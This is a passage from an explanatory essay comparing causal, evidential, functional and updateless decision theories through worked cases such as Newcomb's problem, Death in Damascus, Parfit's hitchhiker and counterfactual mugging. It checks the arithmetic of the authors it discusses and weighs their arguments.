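| Paths that start at the procedure's output | output → act → payoff; output → prediction → box B → payoff | output → act → payoff |
| Paths that start elsewhere | None that matters | lesion → cancer → payoff; lesion → act |

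In Newcomb's problem, two paths lead from the procedure's output to the payoff, one through the agent's act and one through the prediction. If she sets the output to "both boxes", the first path gains her $1,000, but the second makes it 99 percent likely that box B is empty. In the smoking lesion, the only path from the output runs through her act. The lesion has an arrow to the act because it determines her aims, and so which procedure she runs, but no arrow leads from the procedure to the lesion or the cancer. Setting the output to "smoke" therefore changes only whether she smokes. The same rule tells her to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion.

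Gibbard and Harper could turn one problem into the other by changing the names because they were comparing causal graphs. In both causal graphs, an earlier condition has one arrow to the act and another to the factor that determines whether the million is available. Once the agent erases the arrow into her act, the two problems are the same. The functional graphs differ because only the one for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the decision procedure to that factor.

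A functional agent who is nearly certain that she will take one box is also about 99 percent certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't give her a reason to take the other $1,000 as well. To assess two-boxing, she asks what would be true if her procedure returned "both boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have left box B empty. She doesn't simply add $1,000 to the world she believes she is in. Her confidence that the box is full is a belief about what will happen, and she doesn't use it in the comparison.

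*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which functional decision theory differs from CDT. Its graphs give each variable a "mechanism", which determines how that variable responds to the others. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. A functional agent intervenes on this rule instead of on the decision, as a causal agent would, and interprets the arrows as logical and not merely physical.

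In Newcomb's problem, only the change from decision to rule matters. The predictor's method responds to the agent's rule, so even a graph of physical causes has an arrow from the rule to the prediction. The logical interpretation matters if the agent faces a twin running the same source code. Physically changing what one copy does would not affect the other, but changing what the code does wherever it runs would affect both.

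A causal theorist will object that the rule the predictor examined is in the past, so nothing the agent does now can change it. Levinstein and Soares hold that the timing doesn't matter, because a function's output on a given input is the same whenever anyone computes it. A forecast made before the agent was born could therefore depend on that output as much as her act does. CDT and FDT disagree mainly about whether an agent can treat the output as something she controls.

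### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced a story that is more awkward for causal decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book already listed Aleppo.

In Levinstein and Soares's version, the agent values her life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. Death, a perfect predictor, chose his destination yesterday. She will die wherever she goes, so it is sensible to stay in Damascus and save the dollar. A functional agent does this because, when she supposes that her procedure returns "flee", she also supposes that Death's book names Aleppo.

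A causal agent holds Death's location fixed. Let p be her probability that he is in Damascus. Then

Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000

Flee: p × $1,000 − $1

Death goes where she goes, so p is also her probability of staying. If she is 90 percent sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But like Gallow's traveler, she changes her mind once she leans toward fleeing. Yudkowsky and Soares list some bad ways out of this loop. She could delude herself about where she is going, recalculate until Death arrives, or give up after a certain number of rounds.

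Joyce has a better proposal, which builds on Skyrms's model of deliberation. The agent should treat each calculation as new evidence. If fleeing looks better, a rational person in her place is more likely to flee, so Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. She should revise her probabilities gradually, without jumping to certainty, and recalculate until the figures stop moving. They stop when

(1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000 − 1

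p = 0.5005

She is then 50.05 percent confident that she will stay and 49.95 percent confident that she will flee, and is indifferent between the two. Joyce says that she may do either. Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells her only what to believe at the end of deliberation, not what to do. Levinstein and Soares reject that answer because they want a decision theory to guide action. They have her choose by tossing a mental coin that seems random to her but that Death can predict. Just under half the time, she pays a dollar to flee to Aleppo and dies there.

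Gibbard and Harper did not consider the instability a defect in CDT. They argued that any reason the man has to think he will go to Aleppo is also a reason to think he would live longer in Damascus, and vice versa, so whatever he does really will turn out to have been a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is true only if we imagine him changing his destination without Death's forecast changing too, which is strange to imagine when the predictor is perfect.

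The lost dollar matters little, but Joyce's agent values each act at $499.50 even though she is rightly certain that either will kill her. Ahmed devised a case in which valuing acts this way leads to a much worse decision.

### A coin that Death can't predict

In Ahmed's Random Coin case, fleeing is free. A stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. She can toss it to decide where to go. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but can only guess how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts perfectly where she will go.

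| | Value according to CDT | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Go without the coin | At least $500 | $0 |
| Buy the coin | $499 | $499 |

The causal agent correctly values the coin at $500 less its price, since it gives her a 50 percent chance of survival. Her mistake is in how she values choosing without it. She values staying at (1 − p) × $1,000 and fleeing at p × $1,000, and at least one of these must be $500 or more whatever p is. That is more than the coin is worth after its price, so in Yudkowsky and Soares's example she refuses it and dies.

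Her free mental coin doesn't help. The causal calculation values it at $500 wherever Death is, because she treats his location as independent of how the coin lands. A truly random coin that costs a dollar then looks worse than the mental coin she already has.

Evidential and functional agents both buy the coin. A functional agent reasons that if her procedure returned "stay" or "flee", Death would have known, so neither option is worth anything. Death can forecast only her procedure, and buying the coin makes her action depend on something else as well. Levinstein and Soares say that EDT gets the right answer for the wrong reason, because it counts every correlation and so would also have an agent pay the termite blackmailer.

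A causal theorist can point out that the $500 measures how well an act would turn out if Death's location stayed the same. It isn't a forecast of what the agent will get, and she knows that she will die. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this description but think it makes the problem worse, because the agent has an accurate belief about what will follow from refusing the coin and still bases her choice on a different number.

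Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse to buy the coin in practice. But they concede that the case is an objection only to versions of CDT like Joyce's and Arntzenius's, and that another version might recommend buying it.

### A dominated act that pays more

Their own case, Death on Olympus, is meant to be a problem for every standard version. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. She values escaping Death at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she will talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

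| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column, Olympus is worse than either city. A causal agent therefore never climbs, whatever probabilities she settles on, and Death finds her in one of the cities, where she gets nothing. A functional agent considers only the diagonal, where she and Death are in the same place, so she climbs Olympus and gets $500.

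Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal theorists can't settle the dispute by saying that no rational agent takes a dominated act, because testing for dominance requires deciding what stays fixed while the act changes. A causal theorist keeps Death's location fixed, while a functional theorist keeps fixed the match between his location and the agent's, which makes climbing better than going to either city. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the causal test to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, while the sum is still 7336.

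This reply shows that the dominance argument relies on the causal way of imagining alternatives, but not that this way is wrong. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem already accepts that a dominated act can be the one that makes people richer. She can object to climbing Olympus as she objects to one-boxing, because anyone who climbed and met Death there would have been $500 better off in either city. Levinstein and Soares themselves don't count Newcomb's problem as decisive, because intuitions about it are so divided. Olympus has the same structure, and readers may well divide over it too. Random Coin is more persuasive, since few people would willingly refuse the coin, but it applies to fewer versions of CDT.

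They know of one exception to their claim about Olympus, a theory by Spohn that recommends one-boxing but that he regards as causal. There may be another exception if Death makes his forecast by simulating the agent, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. If she is the simulation and she climbs, she sends Death to Olympus, which is at least as good for the original as sending him to either city, wherever the original goes. Olympus is therefore no longer dominated, and a causal agent who cared about the original could have a reason to climb. This argument wouldn't apply if Death used an appointment book instead of a simulation.

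### Where the dependence stops

FDT would lose its advantage over EDT if too many correlations counted as logical dependence. Levinstein and Soares illustrate one limit on logical dependence with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Suppose 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor looks only at eye color. The forecast may be very accurate, but it doesn't depend on her decision procedure. If the procedure returned "one box", her eyes would still be blue and the predictor would still have left box B empty, so she takes both boxes.

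An agent who knows all this would also take both boxes under EDT, because once she knows her eye color, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. The theories disagree if most brown-eyed people take one box and she does not know her eye color. Taking one box would then be evidence that her eyes are brown and that box B is full, so an evidential agent would take one box. A functional agent would still take both.

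Neal takes up a possibility that Eells dismissed, a lesion that changes people's decision rule. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but people with the lesion tend to adopt a rule that tells them to smoke. The tickle defense doesn't apply, because smokers and abstainers have the same beliefs and desires. Neal thinks one should smoke anyway. He adds that an evidential agent would apparently pay to find out whether she had the lesion, although she would smoke either way. FDT seems to agree with Neal about smoking, because the lesion influences which procedure a person runs but doesn't depend on what that procedure returns.

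The limit is harder to draw in a problem by the philosopher Andy Egan. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would much prefer a world without them, but you would rather live among them than die. You are also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. It seems you shouldn't press it. Levinstein and Soares think that CDT comes close to this answer if you deliberate in Joyce's way. As you become more inclined to press, you become more confident that you are a psychopath, and you end up very unlikely to press.

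Whether a functional agent presses the button depends on what a psychopath is. Levinstein and Soares prefer to say that psychopaths are simply people who would do certain things in certain circumstances. The agent's decision procedure determines what she would do, so if it returned "press", she would be a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares accept that people are born psychopaths or not, and that pressing the button can't change this. But if psychopathy consists of dispositions to act, whether she is a psychopath depends logically on what her procedure returns, so she never presses.

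They also mention a different reading, on which psychopathy bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls her actions directly. The case is then more like the smoking lesion, and a functional agent would hold fixed her probability of being a psychopath and press the button if it was low enough. We can't tell from the story which reading is right, so a functional agent has to know more about psychopathy than the story provides.

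### Murder Lesion

A similar difficulty arises in a problem that Joyce discussed at length. You have a gun aimed at a despot, and you care only whether shooting will leave your fellow citizens better off. Hitting him is worth 10, not shooting is worth 0, and missing is worth −30 because he takes revenge. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80 percent shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10 percent shoot, and they always hit.

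At first, a causal agent puts her probability of having the lesion at 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But leaning toward shooting is evidence that she has the lesion. Her deliberation settles when her probability of having it reaches 0.25, since shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0.

Levinstein and Soares conclude that she shoots 25 percent of the time, however strong the correlation. This confuses the probability of the lesion with the probability of shooting. On their figures, two thirds of people who shoot have the lesion, compared with about 5.3 percent of people who don't. If s is her probability of shooting, then

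0.667 × s + 0.053 × (1 − s) = 0.25

s ≈ 0.32

So she shoots about 32 percent of the time. The 25 percent figure and the average payoff of −7.5 derived from it are correct only when the correlation is nearly perfect. With the stated rates, the average payoff is about −5.4, which is still worse than never shooting.

A functional agent can't simply do the same with the procedure's output in place of the act because, as Levinstein and Soares point out, the lesion can't change the output of a fixed function. If people with the lesion shoot more often, the function must not always control what they do. The problem doesn't specify how this works, so Levinstein and Soares fill in the details.

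In their version, everyone is born as either a shooter or an abstainer. With probability y, a shooter shoots and an abstainer abstains, whatever FDT recommends. With probability 1 − y, they do as FDT recommends. People with the lesion are shooters with probability x, and people without it are abstainers with probability x. If both x and y are 0.9 (figures invented here), a population of 1,000 divides as follows:

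| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Total payoff if they shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot automatically | 162 | 72 | −4,140 |
| Abstain automatically | 18 | 648 | They never shoot |
| Do as FDT recommends | 20 | 80 | +200 |

FDT can make a difference only to the 100 people in the bottom row. One in five of them has the lesion, as in the whole population, so it is better for them to shoot. In general, a recommendation to shoot adds

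(1 − y) × [0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10] = 2 − 2y

to the average payoff, which is 0.2 in this example. A functional agent therefore shoots. People who shoot still do much worse on average than people who don't, with a payoff of about −11.8 against 0, because most of them are automatic shooters. Levinstein and Soares say that this is due to factors outside FDT's control.

This reply is principled in that it applies the same rule as before, which is to count only what varies with the procedure's output. A group of 1,000 people in this situation would do worse if FDT recommended abstaining. Comparing shooters with abstainers is as misleading here as comparing people who took the supplement with people who didn't.

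But the answer depends heavily on details that the original problem leaves out. In their version, the procedure is equally likely to be in control whether or not a person has the lesion. Joyce's story suggests something else, since it describes people who lack the nerve to pull the trigger. Suppose that everyone's procedure returns "shoot", but that only 80 percent of people with the lesion and 10 percent of people without it can bring themselves to do it. This matches the stated rates exactly. The average payoff would be

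0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4

and a functional agent would abstain. So FDT gives a sensible answer to both versions but no answer to the problem as stated. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that different details can produce different correct solutions, and say they know of none that causes trouble for FDT.

They are less fair to CDT. They criticize the causal agent for losing money in the original problem, but let the functional agent answer a more detailed one. If a causal agent in that version knew that her own deliberation controlled her choice, the choice would give her no evidence about the lesion. She would keep her probability at 0.2 and shoot too, without any instability.

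Their appeal to factors outside FDT's control also resembles what two-boxers say about the empty box. They can use this argument in Murder Lesion and reject it in Newcomb's problem only because they hold that a forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure and a lesion doesn't. The case is consistent with that claim but doesn't independently support it.

### Which predictors create a real conflict

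Neal argues that any predictor we could build today would have to work much like the eye-color predictor, even though that example may seem artificial. It would sort people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy. It would first run trials on other people to find out how often those in each category take one box. The people in these trials would have to believe that the predictor was already reliable.

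Suppose 80 percent of the population belongs to one category and 20 percent to another, and that 5 percent of the larger category and 55 percent of the smaller one take one box. A predictor that predicts each person will choose as most of her category does will be correct for 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one, it will be correct for 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers. That is far above the 50.05 percent needed for EDT and CDT to disagree.

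A predictor's accuracy alone is not enough to make EDT and CDT conflict, as the case of the philosophy student on the game show illustrates. Neal shows that they can conflict if the agent doesn't know her category, which is plausible when it depends on brain volume or gene variants, or if she knows it but has no idea how its members tend to choose. The biggest threat to the conflict is her knowledge of her own thinking, because if she hits on what seems an unusually clever argument for two-boxing, she may doubt that statistics about her category apply to her.

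Where there is a conflict, Neal favors two-boxing. He supports this with an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. An agent who thinks she is typical will treat her choice as evidence of what the majority does, so EDT recommends one box. But within any population, the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection does not apply to them.

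By the reasoning of the eye-color case, a functional agent should also take both boxes when the predictor uses categories, unless the forecast depends on her decision procedure. It may, because the predictor learned about her category by watching other people choose. If some of them reason as she does, their choices were outputs of her own procedure, and so the forecast depends on it. With the usual amounts, one-boxing is better if it raises the probability of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a slight overlap between her procedure and theirs could be enough. Levinstein and Soares admit that there is no full theory of when two different procedures are similar enough to count, so FDT has no definite verdict on the kind of Newcomb problem that someone could actually set up.

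Neal makes an exception to his two-boxing advice when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. Suppose that a causal agent gives herself an even chance of being the simulation and wants the original to do well. If she is the original, taking one box loses her $1,000, and if she is the simulation, it gains the original $1,000,000. On average, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

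Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being accurately enough, partly because quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. He notes that a program on a digital computer would be easy to copy and run in advance, but he sets that case aside because Newcomb's problem is about people. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to often face predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem, since other agents can duplicate or inspect their code.

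If Neal is right about simulation, EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking one box when the predictor works by running a conscious copy of the agent. CDT and FDT clearly differ only if the predictor tracks the agent's reasoning in some other way, so that she can be certain she is not a copy. Death's appointment book is a predictor of this kind, but the story doesn't explain how anyone could have compiled it.

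## Whether the fault is missing structure or updating on evidence

FDT departs from EDT in two ways. First, a functional agent uses a graph of what depends on her decision procedure, while an evidential agent needs only probabilities. Second, evidential and causal agents revise their probabilities after an observation and then compare their acts. A functional agent leaves her probabilities unchanged and asks what would follow if her procedure returned one act or another when given that observation. In the formulas, EDT and CDT condition on the observation x, while in FDT x appears only inside F(x).

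Soares and Fallenstein treat these as separate ideas, which they call logical counterfactuals and policy selection. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to each possible observation. But Yudkowsky and Soares blame EDT's failure only on the missing structure, saying that its agents respect too many correlations. If choosing a policy in advance could repair EDT without a graph, that explanation would be at best incomplete.

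### What updating costs

In a problem from Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. The agent values her survival at $1,000,000.

An evidential agent who reached the city would refuse to pay. She would already be safe, so paying would only be news that she was $1,000 poorer. A causal agent would refuse too. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The average results are

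Would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Would refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

A functional agent pays, because in her graph the rescue depends on what her decision procedure outputs in the city. She doesn't treat the rescue as settled just because she has arrived.

Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B only if it expected her to take that box alone on seeing it full. Suppose that it is full. Evidential and causal agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. A functional agent compares what her procedure would earn with each output, including the cases where the predictor errs or she finds the box empty. Let q be her probability of taking both boxes if box B is empty. Then

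One box when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10 × q

Both boxes when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 × q

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) She takes one box whatever q is. Since there is no reason to leave $1,000 beside an empty box, q should be 1, and the values are $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

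Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, even though in each problem the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if she is predicted to give up $1,000 afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people treat the problems differently because of the stories' details, since cheating someone who saved your life also seems immoral. They add that evidential and causal agents would both bind themselves by contract to one-boxing if they had advance notice. A functional agent gets the same benefit without a contract.

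*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. It does seem strange to look at a full box and reject two-boxing because the box would probably be empty. The functional agent accepts that the box is full, but she is assessing a procedure that would seldom encounter a full box if it returned "both boxes".

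Keeping to the policy can also leave the agent worse off. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's problems, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only when expecting payment. Evidential and causal agents pay once it is running, which makes them good targets. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of refusers, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 payment. A functional agent therefore refuses, even when the program is running and she knows she will lose the million. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 percent. (The paper's example of such a rate, 0.011 percent, seems to be a slip for 0.11 percent.) Critics have devised a case called Bomb in which an agent who keeps to a policy of this kind dies.

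### Choosing a policy before looking

Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, built a decision theory around this idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009. It became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact statement of it. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

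EU(f) = the sum, over all possible histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the weight she gives to history E if she implements f. She finds the best mapping before considering any input. When an input arrives, she looks up the corresponding output and has nothing further to calculate.

Counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in the same year, shows how far this departs from ordinary advice. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $1,000. On heads, it gives her $1,000,000 if it predicted that she would pay on tails. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth

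0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. According to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, evidential and causal agents would both see the value of agreeing if someone asked them beforehand, but refuse when the predictor asks for the money. An updateless agent pays, although she knows that the coin landed tails and she will get nothing in return.

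McAllister's formula doesn't say whether M comes from conditioning on f or from intervening. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* separates the two. It defines updateless EDT as the theory you get when an EDT agent chooses a policy as soon as it comes into existence, and updateless CDT in the same way. An updateless evidential agent therefore chooses the policy π that maximizes

the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | π) × U(o)

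where P is her probability before any observation. She has no graph.

The table applies this rule to the main cases. The comparison is a new calculation, not taken from the papers that introduced the cases. It uses the same figures as before, including a 1 percent chance of termites. In the cosmic ray case, a ray and an intention to take the $100 each have a one-in-a-million probability.

| Case | Value of each policy in advance | Updateless EDT | EDT | CDT |
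|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box $990,000; both $11,000 | One box | One box | Both |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay −$10,990; refuse −$990,000 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Transparent Newcomb | One box when full $990,010; both $11,000 | One box | Both | Both |
| XOR blackmail | Pay −$10,990; refuse −$10,000 | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Torture | Pay −$1.09; keep the money $0; same risk of torture | Keeps it | Pays | Keeps it |
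| Baseball bets | Yankees $0.70; Red Sox −$0.70 | Yankees | Red Sox | Yankees |
| Conitzer's bets | Take both bets −2; take only the first +1 | Only the first | Both | Only the first |
| Smoking lesion, no tickle | Smoke $11,000; refrain $990,000 | Refrains | Refrains | Smokes |
| Cosmic ray | Take $100: −$400; take $1: $1 | Takes $1 | Takes $1 | Takes $100 |

In XOR blackmail, the agent's policy is no evidence about termites before the letter comes, so paying is only an expense. Torture is similar because the coin is fair whichever policy John adopts. The $1.09 is the average cost to a prisoner whose policy is to pay.

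The baseball row leaves out two policies. Mary might plan to back the Yankees if she hears that she will win and the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose. But if the Red Sox were going to win the game, neither announcement could be true, because she would back the losing team after hearing "you will win" and the winning team after hearing "you will lose". The opposite plan makes both announcements false whenever the Yankees are going to win. A predictor can always be right only if Mary bets the same way after both announcements, and of the two policies that do this, backing the Yankees is better.

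*Smoking Lesion Steelman* reports that its author had long considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. The author no longer sees the case as a reason to prefer CDT, because updateless EDT also refuses to pay and the essay favors choosing policies in advance anyway.

### The failures that remain

In the last two rows of the table, the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses, so ignoring observations can't help her. If the plan to smoke is as strongly correlated with the lesion as smoking is, an evidential agent will reject the plan for the same reason she would reject the act.

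Planning early enough might break this correlation. *An explanation of decision theories* points out that before it is settled who will have the lesion, wanting not to smoke would not be evidence of avoiding the lesion, so an evidential agent who chose then could plan to smoke. The cosmic ray problem also disappears if the ray can strike only after the agent has adopted a policy, because planning to take the $100 would then not be evidence of a ray. But in both cases, planning helps because the agent chooses before the lesion or the ray can affect her choice. If the ray can alter her choice of policy, the problem returns.

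*Smoking Lesion Steelman* offers a more carefully built example in which half the robots are smoke-lovers. Smoking is worth 10 to them and −1 to the other robots, and being destroyed is worth −100 to every robot. A hunter with a list of the smoke-lovers destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its own aims to decide what to do, but the part of it that forms beliefs has no access to them. Every robot occasionally acts at random.

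If the smoke-lovers smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, so they would start to smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would be a sign of certain destruction, so they would stop. They are indifferent when smokers' risk of destruction is 10 percentage points higher than abstainers', because the difference then cancels the pleasure of smoking. If random acts are rare, the risk is about 60 percent for smokers and 50 percent for abstainers, and smoke-lovers smoke only one and a half times as often as the other robots. Causal smoke-lovers would always smoke, and would be better off by 10 with the same chance of survival. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the evidential robots, because they have no position from which to choose where they know less than they do now.

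It is harder to say what this shows about EDT. One reader replied with different payoffs, under which the causal robot makes the mistake. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that will be destroyed and −90 to one that will survive, while not smoking is worth 0, and that the other robots never want to smoke. Every smoke-lover will be destroyed, so each would gain 10 by smoking. But a causal smoke-lover that gives itself an even chance of being one calculates

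0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, and smokes. In both versions, the robot judges outcomes by aims that it isn't sure it has. The essay itself calls this a bad design for an agent, and another reader defended the causal robot's answer as correct for an agent with so little self-knowledge. The example shows that updatelessness doesn't turn EDT into CDT, but it is weak evidence that EDT is the worse theory.

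### Which departure does the work

XOR blackmail, Torture, the baseball bets and Conitzer's bets are the cases where an evidential agent loses money without having peculiar beliefs about herself. CDT avoids the losses by using a causal graph, and updateless EDT avoids them by choosing a policy in advance. Since either repair is enough, these cases can't show that EDT's fault is missing structure.

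In Parfit's hitchhiker, causal agents have a graph and still die in the desert, so a graph alone is not enough. FDT's broader graph would not be enough either if the agent conditioned on having reached the city and took her rescue for granted.

FDT also needs its treatment of observations in XOR blackmail, though this is less obvious. Suppose a homeowner who follows FDT first imagined her procedure returning "pay" or "refuse" and then conditioned on having received the letter. She would expect termites only if she refused, so she would pay, just like an evidential agent. (She would refuse if she conditioned on the letter first and then held the probability of termites fixed.) A causal agent doesn't have this problem because the letter isn't downstream of her act, whereas in FDT's graph it is downstream of her procedure.

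Only the smoking lesion, the cosmic ray and the robots seem to need structure, and they are the least convincing cases against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning the smoking lesion, the cosmic ray depends on an extreme prior, and the robots case requires an agent that is ignorant of its own aims. Most of the practical case against EDT is therefore a case against updating before choosing. The theoretical objection still holds, because an agent should not treat her act as good news about something the act doesn't influence, even if she seldom loses money by doing so.

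An evidential theory may be able to meet this complaint without a graph. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT, which some functional decision theorists hope to develop. An agent following it would condition not on her act but on the mathematical fact that her procedure returns a certain output. A cosmic ray can change what her brain does, but not what a function returns, so "my procedure returns 'take the $100'" would be no evidence of a ray. It would be no evidence of a lesion either, if the lesion determines only which procedure she runs. But the agent would have to assign probabilities conditional on outputs that the function doesn't return, and nobody has defined such probabilities. Mathematical facts can also be correlated without one depending on the other, so she might still need a way to recognize spurious correlations.

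### Where to choose the policy from

An updateless agent has to decide how much of her evidence to ignore. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, she ignores everything she has learned since the beginning of her life. Isaacs and Levinstein note that this starting point is before anyone has made predictions about her.

A causal planner's choice can depend on whether she plans before or after the prediction is made. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, imagine a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal agent who chooses her policy at any later time will plan to take both boxes, because her plan can't affect the prediction. An evidential planner can still choose one box. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* finds the same difference in counterfactual mugging. Suppose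 an agent becomes updateless on Tuesday, and then learns that the predictor made its forecast on Monday. She won't pay if she was a causal agent before, since becoming updateless didn't cause the forecast, but she may pay if she was an evidential agent, because becoming updateless is evidence of what the predictor forecast.

The agent may never have held the beliefs on which she is supposed to base her choice. The predictor in counterfactual mugging could use a digit of pi instead of a coin, and she might have known the digit long before she heard of the offer. To choose as if she didn't know it, she has to construct a state of mind she has never been in. Going back to her actual childhood beliefs is no better, since many of them were probably false, and she would have no reason to trust a plan based on them.

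This also limits how much updatelessness can help EDT. If an artificial agent's first belief were that it was holding the termite letter, it would have no earlier beliefs from which to choose a policy. To avoid paying, an updateless evidential agent would have to reason from a hypothetical state of ignorance, whereas a causal agent would only need to know that paying doesn't affect termites.

### Causal agents who may be copies

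A causal agent who updates can sometimes follow the same policy as an updateless agent. If the driver in the desert predicts whether she will pay by simulating her arrival in the city, she can't be sure that she has really arrived, so paying might cause the driver to rescue her.

Cooper and colleagues build on a theorem by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about agents of this kind. Under the theorem, a causal agent could follow any policy that is best in advance, provided that she assigns probabilities to where she is by generalizing the thirder answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Her probability of being at a given point must be proportional to how often she would expect to be there if she followed the policy.

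The theorem requires that the world depend on the agent's policy only through exact copies of her, all of whom want the same final outcome. She must have no memory of her earlier choices, so her policy responds only to what she currently observes. The copies must act independently once the policy is fixed, the process must eventually end, and the agent must be able to randomize.

Cooper and colleagues' example of a 75 percent accurate predictor shows why thirding is the right rule. The predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it fills the box at random. One-boxing is worth $750,000 in advance and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. The agent decides once on heads and twice on tails, so a thirder gives herself a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. If she is, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 for the real agent,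 and if she isn't, it loses $1,000. On average, she expects one-boxing to gain

(1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $1,000 = about $332,667

She makes 1.5 decisions on average, and 1.5 times this gain is $499,000, the same as the difference in expected value calculated in advance. A halfer would put her chance of being the simulation at 1/4. She would still take one box here, but if the prize were $2,500, she would take both, because she would calculate that one-boxing had an expected gain of $625 and an expected loss of $750. Yet in advance, one-boxing would be worth $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625.

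The converse of the theorem is false, since a causal agent can also settle on a bad policy. Suppose a forgetful driver's route has two junctions that look alike. Leaving the road at the first is worth $1, leaving at the second is worth nothing, and driving past both is worth $2. The best policy is to keep driving. But if she expects always to turn off, she will be sure that she is at the first junction. Driving on would then take her to the second, where she expects to turn off and get nothing, so she turns off now. CDT permits both policies, while an updateless agent compares their payoffs and chooses to keep driving.

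Cooper and colleagues extend the result to things that resemble the agent without being exact copies. In one example, Dorothea has a twin, Theodora, who decides twice whether to cooperate and doesn't remember the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora does so each time with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is the same as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Over two decisions, that makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. A series of such models could approximate a more complicated formula as closely as desired, as long as it is continuous. If the formula is also differentiable, so that small changes in her policy have a well-defined effect, Cooper and colleagues can give a rule for self-location that makes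 every optimal policy acceptable to CDT.

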